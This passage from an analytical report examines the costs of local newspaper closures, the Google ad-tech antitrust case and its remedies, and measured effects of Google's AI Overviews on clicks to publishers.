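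Heese and colleagues could count only the violations that regulators caught, which is the study's main weakness. They found no significant change in workplace-safety inspections after closures, so stricter enforcement probably doesn't explain the increase. If newspapers used to alert regulators to violations, the true increase may be larger than measured.

The study's own Craigslist test adds little evidence because Craigslist's arrival is a weak instrument for newspaper closures. It raised the probability of a closure by less than half a percentage point, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero. Taken literally, the test's result implies that a closure multiplies a workplace's penalties by about a trillion, which is implausible.

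According to Rebuild Local News, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that banks charged companies roughly 30 basis points more after a local newspaper closed, and Kang and Nam (2025) found that institutional investors from outside the area sold their holdings. Li, Peng and Zhang (2025) linked closures to misconduct by financial advisers. Munevar, Nakhmurina and Samuels (2026) studied public notices instead of closures and found that citizens took less part in local decisions when governments stopped printing the notices in newspapers.

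Companies can replace some of the missing information. Local firms increased voluntary disclosures, such as performance forecasts, by a quarter after their newspaper closed, according to research by White and Kim reported in W. P. Carey magazine. These disclosures help investors, whom the firms want to reassure, but are unlikely to help a worker in an unsafe plant.

### Corruption cases and online substitutes

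*No News is Bad News* (Matherly and Greenwood, 2023) used difference-in-differences to compare federal court districts that lost at least one of 65 major dailies between 1996 and 2018 with districts that lost none. After a closure, prosecutors brought 6.8% more corruption charges per resident, charged 6.0% more defendants and filed 7.3% more cases. Greenwood's 2025 article in the Columbia Journalism Review, *When Local Newspapers Die, Corruption Festers*, gives slightly different figures of 6.9%, 6.8% and 7.4%. Drug prosecutions did not change, which suggests that prosecutors had not simply become more active.

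The increase in charges was not statistically significant in the first year after a closure, but it reached about 9% in the second and at least 13% from the sixth year onwards. The early rise is puzzling because, in a sample of about 1,400 cases, an average of nine years passed between the first illegal act and the charge. Many of the people charged two years after a closure must therefore have started before it, though the closure may have encouraged them to take more.

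Matherly and Greenwood acknowledge that they did not find the mechanism. They tested whether closures changed who ran for office or weakened journalists' scrutiny of officials, and neither explained the result. It is also unclear what happened in court. Greenwood writes that prosecutors became more likely to offer plea deals after a closure, but his employer, George Mason University (2024), reports in a summary that more cases went to trial.

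The study's main weakness is its measure of corruption, which depends on what prosecutors discover and choose to charge. The measure also covers whole court districts, some as large as a state, so a newspaper may have closed far from where the crimes took place.

Federal cases can miss local scandals like the one in Bell, a small city near Los Angeles. Bell's local paper closed in the late 1990s. The city manager's salary rose from $72,000 when he was hired in 1993 to $787,637 by 2010, when the Los Angeles Times exposed it. According to Rebuild Local News, officials had approved the raises at public meetings. After the exposé, the county's district attorney, not a federal prosecutor, charged eight officials.

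Matherly and Greenwood also tested whether nonprofit newsrooms, other online news sites of high and low quality, or the local network Patch could replace a closed daily. None had a statistically significant effect at the 5% level, and Greenwood's article calls their impact on corruption negligible.

Corruption charges were about 5.6% lower after a nonprofit newsroom opened, but the margin of error runs from 14% lower to 3% higher. A 5.6% drop would offset most of the increase that follows a newspaper closure, but the data are also compatible with no effect. The data end in 2018, so they don't cover nonprofit newsrooms that have opened since.

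Gao and colleagues found that closures raised borrowing costs about as much in states with high internet use as in states with low use. But internet use is a poor measure of local reporting, since people can spend a lot of time online without reading about the council. Their comparison of mergers with other closures may be more useful. Borrowing costs rose by a statistically insignificant 3.2 basis points after mergers, in which many of the journalists probably kept their jobs, and by 8.3 after other closures. The effect may depend on how many reporters still cover the town, regardless of whether they work for a newspaper or a website.

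### Why studies of turnout disagree

*The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2011) used the dates on which American dailies opened and closed between 1869 and 2004 to estimate their effect on voting. One additional newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, and most of this effect came from the first paper in a market. But the study concentrated on the years up to 1928, when few voters had another source of daily news.

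In a more recent case, the Cincinnati Post closed in 2007 at the end of a 30-year agreement with its rival, the Enquirer, so a sudden change in local politics is unlikely to have caused the closure. In *Do Newspapers Matter?*, Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido (2009) found that turnout and campaign spending fell in the areas that had relied most on the Post. They call their results imprecise, which is hard to avoid with a single newspaper and a few suburbs.

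*Meet the Press* (Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio, 2014) found that new newspapers in Italy raised turnout in municipal elections, and that the effect was not limited to the first newspaper. The Craigslist study found only suggestive evidence of lower turnout.

These results conflict less than they seem to. An effect of 0.3 percentage points is three voters in a thousand, which researchers can detect in decades of national data but not in a handful of suburbs. The changes studied also differed. A town's first newspaper brings daily news to people who had none, whereas Craigslist led existing papers to cut a job or two, and the readers who left tended to be regular voters.

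The effect on turnout also depends on the type of election. Gentzkow and colleagues found that newspapers' effect on presidential turnout shrank after radio and television arrived, while their effect on congressional turnout persisted. Broadcasters covered the president but were less likely to cover the local congressman. If this is right, losing a newspaper today should affect turnout most in local elections. The Craigslist evidence doesn't fit this pattern, since its only sign of a fall in turnout was in presidential elections, which is another reason to be cautious about that finding.

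Turnout is therefore a weak indicator of the harm. Re-election rates are no better, because studies disagree on how newspapers affect them. Drago and colleagues found that newspapers helped sitting mayors win re-election, Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido found that incumbents did better with less newspaper competition, and Gentzkow and colleagues found no clear effect.

### The $1.1 billion estimate

Rebuild Local News, which campaigns for public support of local journalism, used the borrowing results in a 2026 report that estimates local governments in "news deserts" pay $1.1 billion a year in extra interest. Murphy, who co-wrote the 2020 study, also co-wrote the report.

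Colorado shows how the calculation works. Issuers in the state sold $13.89 billion of municipal bonds in 2025, and 31.5% of its people lived in counties without a newspaper in the data. The report assumes that these counties issued 31.5% of the bonds, or about $4.4 billion. Bonds last about 11 years on average, so it multiplies by 11 to estimate the debt on which they are still paying interest. It then applies a premium of 8.6 basis points:

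$13.89 billion × 0.315 × 11 × 0.00086 ≈ $41.5 million a year

That is about $55 for each household in those counties.

The premium Rebuild Local News used is too high. It is a weighted average of 5 basis points for general obligation bonds, which the organization puts at 40% of borrowing, and 11 for revenue bonds. But Gao and colleagues found roughly 5 for all bonds together. Their estimate for general obligation bonds was 2.1, and the matching estimate for revenue bonds was 9.5, which gives a weighted average of about 6.5.

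The figure of 11 years of debt is also doubtful, because the calculation assumes that Colorado borrowed as much in each of the previous ten years as in 2025. If borrowing had grown by 5% a year, the outstanding debt would equal about 8.7 years of borrowing at the 2025 level. The table shows the effect of these changes, with the national figures scaled in the same proportion.

| Version of the calculation | Colorado, per year | United States, per year |
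|---|---|---|
| As published | $41.5 million | $1.1 billion |
| Premium of 6.5 basis points | $31 million | $0.8 billion |
| Borrowing grew by 5% a year | $33 million | $0.9 billion |
| Both changes | $25 million | $0.7 billion |

Dividing the bonds by population probably makes the estimate too high as well. Counties without a daily tend to be small and sparsely populated, and probably borrow less per person than a city with an airport and several hospitals. The calculation also uses each state's total issuance, including bonds sold by the state government, which Gao and colleagues excluded from their study.

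The most serious problem is that the report applies the premium mostly to counties that Gao and colleagues did not study. They measured what happened when a county lost a daily newspaper, and they left out the 1,863 counties that had no daily at any time between 1996 and 2015. Those counties make up most of the roughly 2,000 that the report calls news deserts. Many of them have a weekly paper. The Local News Initiative, which counts weeklies and other local outlets, finds far fewer counties without any local news source.

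A county that has gone decades without a daily newspaper may have other ways of watching its officials, such as a weekly or a community small enough that people know the treasurer. Or it may have been paying a higher rate all along. The closure study cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it measures the change when a paper closes, not the permanent difference between counties with and without one. Comparing their rates directly would not settle it either, since the two groups differ in size and wealth.

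Some omissions make the estimate too low. The newspaper data are about a decade old, and more papers have closed since. The estimate also leaves out counties whose surviving paper has too few reporters to cover the council. Rebuild Local News calls its figure a lower bound for such reasons, but the problems with the premium and the choice of counties are large enough that the true cost could easily be lower.

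### What a price can and cannot tell us

Putting a price on the lost scrutiny lets a county compare that loss with the cost of preventing it. Rebuild Local News puts a reporter's salary at about $60,000. A county that owes $100 million on revenue bonds and pays ten extra basis points spends $100,000 a year more on interest, so hiring a reporter could save it money if that removed the whole premium. A county that owes $10 million pays only $10,000 more and would need another reason to fund a reporter. A price also gives finance officials a reason to take an interest in the loss, even if they don't care much about journalism.

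But the comparison works only if hiring reporters would lower borrowing costs again. Rebuild Local News calculates that $900 million a year could pay for 15,000 reporters and would return 22% if it eliminated the $1.1 billion in extra borrowing costs. Correcting the estimate of the premium is enough to eliminate that return. Gao and colleagues also found that borrowing costs fell by a statistically insignificant one basis point in 42 counties that gained a newspaper. The new papers were fairly small, so a well-staffed newsroom might still lower costs, but the result doesn't support assuming that the whole premium would disappear.

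Any savings would also arrive slowly, because a new reporter cannot lower the interest on bonds a town has already sold. Even on the report's own figures, lower interest on new bonds would save about $100 million in the first year, while the reporters would cost $900 million. Annual savings would take 11 years to reach $1.1 billion. Over those 11 years, they would total $6.6 billion, compared with $9.9 billion spent on reporters.

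The extra interest can also be a misleading measure of who loses. Taxpayers pay it, but bondholders receive it, and many of them live in the same state. Some of it compensates bondholders for a greater risk of losing money, and some may only reflect that they have less information. The loss to society is the waste and bad decisions that scrutiny would have prevented, which could be larger or smaller than the extra interest. An analyst also cannot simply add the cost of corruption or higher taxes to the $1.1 billion, because lenders may already be charging more because they expect such waste.

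Some harms don't affect the bond market. The invented council in the first section overpaid a councillor's relative by $200,000. Lenders might never notice that, or might think it too small to matter. If the town had no debt, this method would estimate the cost of losing its reporter as zero.

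## Online advertising technology and the slow arrival of proof

Newspapers lost display ads as well as classified ads, as shops and brands followed readers online. Advertisers now buy much of this space through automated auctions, and in April 2025 a US court found that Google had unlawfully monopolised parts of the system that runs them. This report's definition of structural harm excludes unlawful conduct. But lawful changes were cutting the same newspapers' revenue in the same years, so economists and courts have had to separate the effects of those changes from the effects of Google's conduct.

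### How a website sells an ad

When a reader opens a newspaper's web page, the paper's ad server software decides what fills each advertising space. It first checks whether the paper has already sold the space directly to an advertiser. If not, it offers the space to one or more exchanges. Each exchange sends a description of the page and the reader to buying tools, which bid on behalf of thousands of advertisers. The exchange picks the highest bid, takes a fee and returns the result to the ad server, which shows the winning ad before the page finishes loading.

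Google owns a leading product at every stage. Its ad server is DFP, its exchange is AdX, and its buying tools are AdWords for small businesses and DV360 for large advertisers. It therefore acts for both the seller and the buyer while running the auction between them.

Few advertisers can see what happens to their money along the way. In 2020 the British advertisers' association ISBA and the accountants PwC published an audit that followed the spending of 15 large advertisers to 12 publishers. An average pound, or dollar, divided like this:

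| Recipient | Share of each dollar |
|---|---|
| Advertising agency | 7 cents |
| Buying tool | 8 cents |
| Data, ad checking and other buyers' technology | 10 cents |
| Exchange | 8 cents |
| Other sellers' technology | 1 cent |
| Nobody could say | 15 cents |
| Publisher | 51 cents |

Hidden fees, resale of the same space between exchanges, currency conversion and data errors could all contribute to the 15 untraced cents, so the money was not necessarily stolen. Although the participating companies had agreed to help, the auditors could match only 31 million of 267 million ads from one end of the chain to the other. The publisher's 51-cent share was therefore measured on only about 12% of the ads, bought by well-known brands from well-known sites.

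A second ISBA and PwC audit, published about three years later, put the publisher's share at 65 cents, up 14 from the first audit, and the untraced share at 3 cents, down 12. Much of the publishers' apparent gain may therefore be money that had always reached them but that the first audit did not trace.

The Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, reported a worse figure in 2023, but it was measuring something else. It found that only 36 cents of each dollar entering a buying tool reached consumers. Fees took 29 cents, and another 35 went on ads that nobody could see, ads "viewed" by software, and ads on sites built only to carry advertising. A local newspaper could be paid in full for the ads it ran and still lose revenue, because some of those 35 cents might otherwise have gone to it.

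None of these audits measures harm to publishers. A newspaper that sells ads by hand also has to pay its sales staff. To find what a publisher lost to misconduct, an analyst needs to know what it would have received if the companies in the middle had competed fairly.

### Four reasons for the same loss

Newspapers would have lost display revenue even with a fair auction. Many readers moved to social networks and video, and advertisers followed them. The price of advertising space also fell as it became abundant, because a printed paper has a limited number of pages while the web keeps adding them. Targeting hurt newspapers too. A platform that knows who is shopping for a car can show them a dealer's ads on other sites, so the dealer no longer has to pay the local paper's price for space on its motoring page.

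The fourth cause is the one the court examined. Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had unlawfully monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and for exchanges selling "open-web display" ads (ads on ordinary websites rather than in search results or social networks). She also found that Google had unlawfully tied DFP to AdX, so that publishers who wanted one had to use the other. The government failed to prove a further claim about the tools advertisers use.

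In *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, Montoya (2026) names several of the policies at issue. Under First Look, Google's exchange could buy a space before rivals could bid. Under Last Look, it could see the best rival offer before deciding whether to beat it. If a rival exchange bid $4 for a space worth $5 to one of Google's advertisers, Google could take it for slightly over $4. If the space was worth only $3, Google could let the rival have it. The rival tended to win the spaces that Google's bidders did not want, which gave it a reason to bid less and made it harder to grow. Google's later Unified Pricing Rules stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for Google than for other buyers.

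The table uses a made-up newspaper to show how hard it is to divide a loss in ad revenue among its causes. It assumes that the newspaper shows fewer ads because readers move away, that ads sell for less because ad space is abundant and targeting is better elsewhere, and that misconduct reduces the publisher's share of the price.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ads shown | 10 million | 8 million |
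| Price advertisers pay per thousand | $10 | $5 |
| Publisher's share | 60% | 50% |
| Publisher's revenue | $60,000 | $20,000 |

The paper has lost $40,000. If everything else had changed but its share had stayed at 60%, it would now earn $24,000, so misconduct cost it $4,000, a tenth of the loss. But if the share had fallen first, when the paper was still showing 10 million ads at $10, misconduct alone would have cost it $10,000, a quarter of the loss. Both sums are correct, but a damages court would want the smaller one, because it would ask how much more the paper would have earned without the misconduct if the other changes had still happened.

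The columns are also less separate than they look in the table. If Google's rules weakened rival bidders, misconduct caused some of the fall in price. And if the newspaper earned less per ad, it may have put more ads on its pages and driven readers away, so the first row could also include some of the effect of misconduct.

### How economists and courts separate the causes

One approach compares the fee on Google's ad exchange, AdX, which was usually about 20%, with competitors' fees. If a company keeps charging more for years without losing its customers, it probably has market power. The comparison can understate that power, because when a dominant firm's price is high, its rivals may also charge more than they would in a competitive market. It can also overstate it, because a cheaper exchange may bring fewer buyers.

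Economists can also compare prices before and after a rule change, ideally against publishers it did not affect, much as researchers used Craigslist's arrival in different cities. In 2019, however, Google switched to a new type of auction that ended Last Look and, at about the same time, introduced the Unified Pricing Rules. A before-and-after comparison would therefore mix the effects of ending one disputed policy with those of starting another. Google's own auction experiments could provide better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them unless a lawsuit forces Google to disclose them.

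The court had to decide which products competed with one another, whether Google had monopoly power over them, and whether it had gained or kept that power by excluding rivals. It did not have to decide how much each cause contributed to the decline of newspapers. A publisher can therefore prove that Google broke the law without showing that Google caused most of the publisher's losses, or any of its redundancies.

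Calculating damages requires an estimate of the fee that an exchange would have charged under fair competition, which cannot be observed. For example, a publisher might sell $10 million of ads through an exchange that keeps 20%, or $2 million. If fair competition would have cut the fee to 12%, the overcharge is $800,000; if only to 16%, it is $400,000. The estimate also depends on who would have gained from the lower fee. If a quarter of the $800,000 would have gone to advertisers, the publisher's loss is $600,000. American antitrust law triples the damages in a successful private claim, here to $1.8 million, so a small change in the assumed fee can change the award substantially.

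Such a model usually keeps the number of ads sold at its actual level. This understates the publisher's loss if higher payments would have let the publisher produce more journalism and attract more readers, and overstates it if advertisers were about to leave for streaming services regardless of the fee.

### Google's reply

Google argued at trial that the government had drawn the market too narrowly. It said an advertiser unhappy with website banners can spend the money on social networks, shopping sites or phone apps instead, so Google competes with companies such as Meta and Amazon. It also said publishers chose its tools because they were simple, cheap and effective. Both arguments have some merit. Advertisers did move to other kinds of ads in large numbers, and small sites with no sales staff benefited from a system that filled their ad space automatically.

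A publisher cannot respond to high exchange fees by turning its website into a streaming service. Its relevant alternatives are other ways to sell its own ad space, and Judge Brinkema accepted the narrower markets for ad servers and exchanges. The benefits to small sites also do not show that the exchange had to be tied to the ad server, since a good exchange could have worked with other companies' ad servers.

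The argument about decline returned when the court considered remedies. In its post-trial brief, Google pointed to the fall in open-web display advertising, the growth of streaming, retail and in-app ads, and the ways AI was already changing competition. It warned that a forced sale could endanger small and medium-sized publishers such as WikiHow. The Department of Justice replied in its own brief that open-web display remained vital to a free internet and that advances in AI would probably strengthen Google's relative advantages.

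Both sides could be partly right. AI answers could shrink the market for ads on ordinary websites while leaving Google with a larger share of it. The court might then fix the ad auction after newspaper websites have lost readers.

### The rulings and the claims for damages

On 2 September 2026 Brinkema declined to break up Google. According to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026), Google's lawyers had told her that the exchange handles 55 million requests a second and has to keep working. Government lawyers had warned that if Google kept control of all its tools, it could manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect".

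In Montoya's account of the full opinion, the judge considered a sale too complex, noted that the government had no committed buyer, and thought that data sharing and compatibility rules would achieve the same result. She also thought AI could "threaten the stability and growth" of open-web display ads, though she accepted that it had made less headway there than in search. Montoya, a critic of the ruling, objects that interested buyers could hardly commit before inspecting the business.

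Google must now make AdX and DFP work with Prebid, an open-source system for running auctions across several exchanges, and AdX must send live bids to other companies' ad servers. The Department of Justice (2026) presents this as substantial relief and reports that the court rejected Google's view that such a case should not aim to end a monopoly. But the order lasts six years instead of the 15 the government wanted, and it exempts DV360 from the data-sharing and compatibility rules.

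The start date was still in dispute a month later. *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the government wanted Google to open the exchange within six months, while Google wanted 12, and up to 24 for publishers outside the United States. The two sides also disagreed about the monitor's powers and access to data. This second disagreement may matter more than the deadline, since a monitor who cannot see how the auction works will struggle to notice whether Google is favouring itself.

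An appeal could add years. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the department praised the decision but left open the option of contesting the refusal to order a sale. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*, written before the ruling, estimated that a full appeal would take 18 to 30 months.

The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for favouring its own ad exchange, and told it to propose a way to end its conflicts of interest. The Commission provisionally thought Google would have to sell part of the business. Google said it would appeal, and later offered changes that did not include a sale. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, contrasts the Commission's view with the American ruling. The two authorities made similar findings about Google's conduct but differed on the remedy.

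The American government did not seek compensation for publishers, but before the remedies trial the Department of Justice asked the court to take some of Google's profits and use them to foster competition. Montoya describes the proposal as a fund, financed by half of Google's revenue from AdX and DFP, that would have helped pay publishers' switching costs.

Publishers have to bring their own claims to recover their losses. Gannett, then the largest American newspaper chain, sued in New York in 2023. In October 2025 the New York judge ruled that publishers could rely on the Virginia court's findings without proving the monopoly again. They still have to show causation and the size of their losses. In the Netherlands, 32 European media groups filed a claim in 2024 for €2.1 billion, which is their own estimate of their losses. Rival exchanges are also seeking damages. Digiday's *Everything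 you need to know about the closing stages* lists suits by Magnite, OpenX and PubMatic.

### How long proof took

Regulators had examined Google's advertising business before the lawsuits began. The US Federal Trade Commission approved Google's purchase of DoubleClick, the company behind DFP, in December 2007. One commissioner, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented because she expected the combined company to transform the market. The deal closed in 2008. France's competition authority fined Google €220 million in 2021 for favouring its own advertising tools, four years before the American finding.

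Warnings about newspapers also came early. In 2009 the sociologist Paul Starr predicted in *The New Republic* that their decline would bring more corruption. Two years later the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telecoms, published a long report on the shortage of local reporting that holds officials to account. When Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, the trade group News/Media Alliance warned of a catastrophic loss of traffic.

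| Change | Start | First warning | First causal study | First official finding | Start to causal study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist | 2000, expansion beyond the Bay Area | 2004, estimate of Bay Area papers' losses | 2014 for prices; 2021 for staff, coverage and votes | 2011, FCC report on local reporting generally | 14 to 21 years |
| Newspaper closures | 1996, first closures in the borrowing study | 2009, Starr | 2009 for turnout; 2020 for borrowing costs | 2011, the same FCC report | 13 to 24 years |
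| Advertising technology | 2008, Google buys DoubleClick | 2007, Harbour's dissent | 2024, experts' evidence at trial, on fees and auctions | 2021 in France; 2025 in the United States | About 16 years |
| AI Overviews | May 2024, US launch | May 2024, News/Media Alliance | 2026, for clicks and visits | None listed; the European Commission opened an inquiry in December 2025 | About 2 years |

The dates involve some judgement. Drafts of several studies circulated before publication, and many of the closures happened long after 1996. The study of the Cincinnati Post appeared only two years after that paper closed, although its results were imprecise. The advertising row also doesn't show effects on the public, because the trial evidence covered what publishers paid, not whether anyone still reported on the council.

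Evidence seems to have come faster for AI Overviews, but only for an early step in the causal chain. Experimental evidence on clicks arrived after about two years, which is best compared with the 14 years it took to establish Craigslist's effect on newspaper prices. There is no equivalent yet of the finding on votes for AI answers.

### What made it slow, and what could be faster

Someone warned about Craigslist and advertising technology at least ten years before the first causal study of each, and in the Google case the warning came before the purchase. Starr's warning about closures appeared in the same year as the first study of turnout, but 11 years before the study of borrowing costs. An earlier warning would probably have helped little, because the delay came from getting data, waiting for effects to appear, and publishing or litigating the results.

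Much of the delay in proving harm from advertising technology arose because companies kept the data private. The ISBA audit shows that even willing companies could piece together little of it, and the government had to sue to obtain Google's internal records. A monitoring body set up early could remove much of this delay if companies had to keep records of fees, bids and referrals in a common format and let approved researchers use them. Voluntary access would help less, because a company could withdraw it when the results became awkward.

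The lack of a baseline is the easiest problem to prevent. Djourelova and colleagues had one for newspaper staffing only because a trade publisher had been printing its yearbooks since before Craigslist. If someone had entered those yearbooks into a database each year, a team could have looked for staff cuts by about 2009, whereas the first draft of the study came out in 2021. The team would have had less data on the cities Craigslist entered later, but 12 years is a long time to wait for that data.

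Publication adds several more years. The Craigslist study took four years to go from draft to final version. Its finding on national politicians changed in that time, so the review may have been worthwhile. A monitoring body could publish its method before the results arrive, then release provisional estimates every quarter, with corrections. Officials could use the early figures to take lower-stakes steps, such as asking for more data, while they waited for the reviewed version.

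The full effect of a newspaper closure on borrowing costs took about three years to appear, and no amount of data from the first month would have revealed it. In the meantime, monitors can use clicks, revenue and staffing to forecast the public harm, but not to confirm it.

Litigation is slow partly for good reasons, since a company facing a break-up should be able to answer the evidence. The American government sued Google in January 2023, won on liability in April 2025 and got its remedies ruling in September 2026. Better records would shorten the argument over facts but not the appeals. A regulator that only wants to know whether publishers are losing money, not whether anyone broke the law, can avoid most of this delay.

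The table includes only changes whose effects someone eventually measured, a bias that better dates would not fix. A harm that nobody traced has no date for its first causal study, so the true average lag is longer than the table suggests, possibly much longer. The table also omits warnings that came to nothing, which nobody had reason to study, so its four rows cannot show whether early warnings are usually right. In the 1930s, for example, American newspaper publishers feared radio enough to try to restrict its news bulletins, but daily newspaper circulation kept growing for decades.

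## Measuring what AI answers in search do to publishers

The browser-extension experiment by Agarwal and Sen gave the first randomised evidence from outside Google on how AI Overviews affect clicks. Radsch (2026) recounts in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that an American court had already turned down a remedy for publishers in 2025 because it had no evidence from them.

### Hiding the summaries

In January 2026, Agarwal and Sen recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. To qualify, participants had to use Google as their main search engine, browse only in Chrome, and have a recent history of ordinary desktop browsing. The 1,065 who qualified installed an extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks.

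The extension removed every AI Overview for 374 randomly chosen participants and moved the other results up to fill the space. A control group of 396 saw Google as usual. The remaining 295 were sent to AI Mode, the exploratory part of the study. In the two main groups, over 95% of people noticed no change to Google or were unsure, so they are unlikely to have adjusted their behaviour to suit the researchers.

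In the April 2026 draft, people clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search when they saw an Overview and 0.61 times when the extension hid it. In a June revision, as summarised by the marketing news site PPC Land, outside clicks were 39.8% lower with the Overview, and 73% of searches were zero-click (the user visited no outside website), compared with 54% when the extension hid it.

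Searches that triggered no Overview served as the placebo test. On those searches, the control group clicked 0.63 times per search and the other group 0.66 times, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experiment also found no change in clicks on ads, but people clicked an ad only about once in 50 searches with an Overview, so it could have missed a modest change.

Nearly all of the effect came from Overviews at the very top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them. Hiding those raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding Overviews lower on the page made no difference. This doesn't prove that moving the summaries down would restore the clicks, because Google may put them lower on searches where people would click anyway.

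Users who saw the summaries rated Google no higher than users who did not. Both groups gave it about four out of five for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding things. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal conceded to Seufert that people answering a survey after two weeks might have forgotten small gains in convenience. The average control user made 98 searches, about 41 of which would have had an Overview. If each Overview saved ten seconds, the user would have gained about seven minutes over the two weeks, a useful saving but one that is easy to forget. The survey could detect a larger change, since people sent to AI Mode gave Google only about three out of five.

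Two weeks is also little time to change a habit. Sen told Seufert that after the first two weeks, the researchers swapped the two main groups for participants who kept the extension, and again found more clicks when the summaries were hidden. That makes a brief novelty effect less likely, but it can't show how people will search after several more years of AI answers.

### What a 40% fall means for all searches

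The 39.8% applies only to searches with an Overview, which made up about 42% of all searches in the April draft. This gives the following averages.

| Type of search | Share of searches | Clicks per search with Overviews | Clicks per search without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers an Overview | 42% | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Does not trigger one | 58% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| All searches | 100% | 0.525 | 0.622 |

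Overviews therefore reduced total clicks by about 16%:

(0.622 − 0.525) ÷ 0.622 ≈ 0.16

Multiplying 42% by the draft's 38% fall gives the same answer only because both types of search would lead to clicks at about the same rate without the summaries. If Google showed Overviews mainly on searches that would rarely lead to a click even without them, the total loss would be smaller.

The effect on zero-click searches also looks smaller across all searches. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to an outside website. AI is not responsible for all of them. In the experiment, 50% of searches ended that way in the group that saw no summaries, compared with 60% in the control group.

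The 16% depends on how often Overviews appear, and other researchers have found very different rates. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite outside audits that put the share at about 18% of searches. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found Overviews on 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches run in March and April 2026, but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The table shows the total loss of clicks at each rate, assuming that every Overview reduces clicks by 39.8% and that searches with and without one would otherwise attract equal numbers of clicks.

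| Searches | Share with an Overview | Implied fall in all clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment, June revision | 41% | 16% |
| Outside audits | 18% | 7% |
| Trending searches | 13.7% | 5% |
| Trending searches phrased as questions | 64.7% | 26% |

A newspaper whose readers mostly search for today's news is probably closer to the third row than the first, while a site that explains how to prune roses is probably closer to the last.

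### Comparing Wikipedia's languages

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's comparison of Wikipedia in different languages, described earlier, found that search visits fell by about 5%. They estimate that English Wikipedia lost roughly 100 million visits a month as a result. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a fall of about 15% from the same study, apparently from an earlier version, but the October 2026 version gives about 5%.

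The gap between 5% and the experiment's 16% is smaller than it looks. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, where Overviews launched first. If American readers accounted for the whole effect, their search visits fell by about 13% (5.1 ÷ 0.40). This adjustment is rough because some readers elsewhere also got Overviews before the study's data end in December 2024. The experiment also took place more than a year later, when Google was showing Overviews more often, and its volunteers may have been unusually active searchers.

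It was not obvious beforehand that the effect would be negative. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note that earlier research mostly found Google News helped publishers. When Google News was unavailable in Spain, for example, Spanish publishers lost traffic. But Google News mostly sent people to articles, whereas an Overview can answer the question itself. Overviews also link to their sources, but Agarwal and Sen report in ProMarket that those links produced only about 8% of clicks.

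Some websites may gain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found more comments and more commenters in Reddit communities exposed to AI Overviews. Reddit appears often in the summaries but seldom ranks near the top of the ordinary results, so it has less traffic to lose when people ignore those results.

### Pew's browsing panel

Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Across their 68,879 Google searches, people clicked an ordinary result 8% of the time when an AI summary appeared and 15% of the time when none did, according to eMarketer's *Google denies that AI Overviews harm referral traffic, but data says otherwise* and UCLA Anderson Review.

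The searches in this comparison differ in more than whether they had a summary, because Google does not add summaries at random. According to Fortune (2025), Pew found them on 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but on only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types "Facebook" almost certainly wants to visit the site, while someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce might not have clicked anything even before AI Overviews existed.

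Google told Search Engine Journal that Pew had used a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* points out that Google did not say what the flaws were or offer its own figures.

The experiment helps show how much this problem matters. Comparing the control group's searches in Pew's way gives 0.38 clicks with an Overview and 0.63 without, a gap of 40%. The randomised comparison in the same draft gives 38%, so the unfair comparison was off by only about two percentage points in this sample. Pew studied different people almost a year earlier, so its error could be larger, but the objection alone is not enough reason to dismiss its result.

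### Series from trade bodies and traffic firms

Companies that sell search-marketing tools and services often report larger losses. One of them, Ahrefs, estimated that Overviews cut clicks to top-ranked pages by 34.5% in a 2025 study and by 58% in a 2026 study, according to PPC Land. Top-ranked pages lose more clicks than most. In the experiment, clicks on the first ordinary result fell 48%, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search, when an Overview appeared above it.

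Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that for searches with an Overview, clicks on ordinary results fell by 61% between June 2024 and September 2025. But clicks on ads for the same searches fell by 68%, and hiding Overviews had no detectable effect on ad clicks in the experiment. According to UCLA Anderson Review, searches without an Overview also lost 41% of their clicks in a year. Something besides Overviews must therefore have contributed to the declines Seer measured, although nobody has established what.

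Some of the most alarming numbers cover only selected searches. DMG Media, which owns MailOnline, reported losing nearly 90% of clicks on certain searches, according to Search Engine Journal, but that figure is weak evidence about its total traffic.

Britain's Association of Online Publishers (AOP) published a broader survey of eight large publishing groups. Reeves (2026), in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*, reports that the groups' traffic from Google fell by 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. News publishers lost about 5%, while consumer and business titles lost 18%. If the overall rate continued, the traffic would halve by the third quarter of 2027.

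The arithmetic is right, but it extends one quarter's change over more than two years. Comparing spring with winter also mixes in seasonal changes. Visits to sports pages rose by 37% and to travel pages by 22%, probably because of the sporting calendar and holiday planning. Digital Content Next, an American trade body, avoided this seasonal problem by comparing eight weeks in mid-2025 with the same weeks a year earlier. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports that the median loss of Google search traffic among the trade body's members was 10%.

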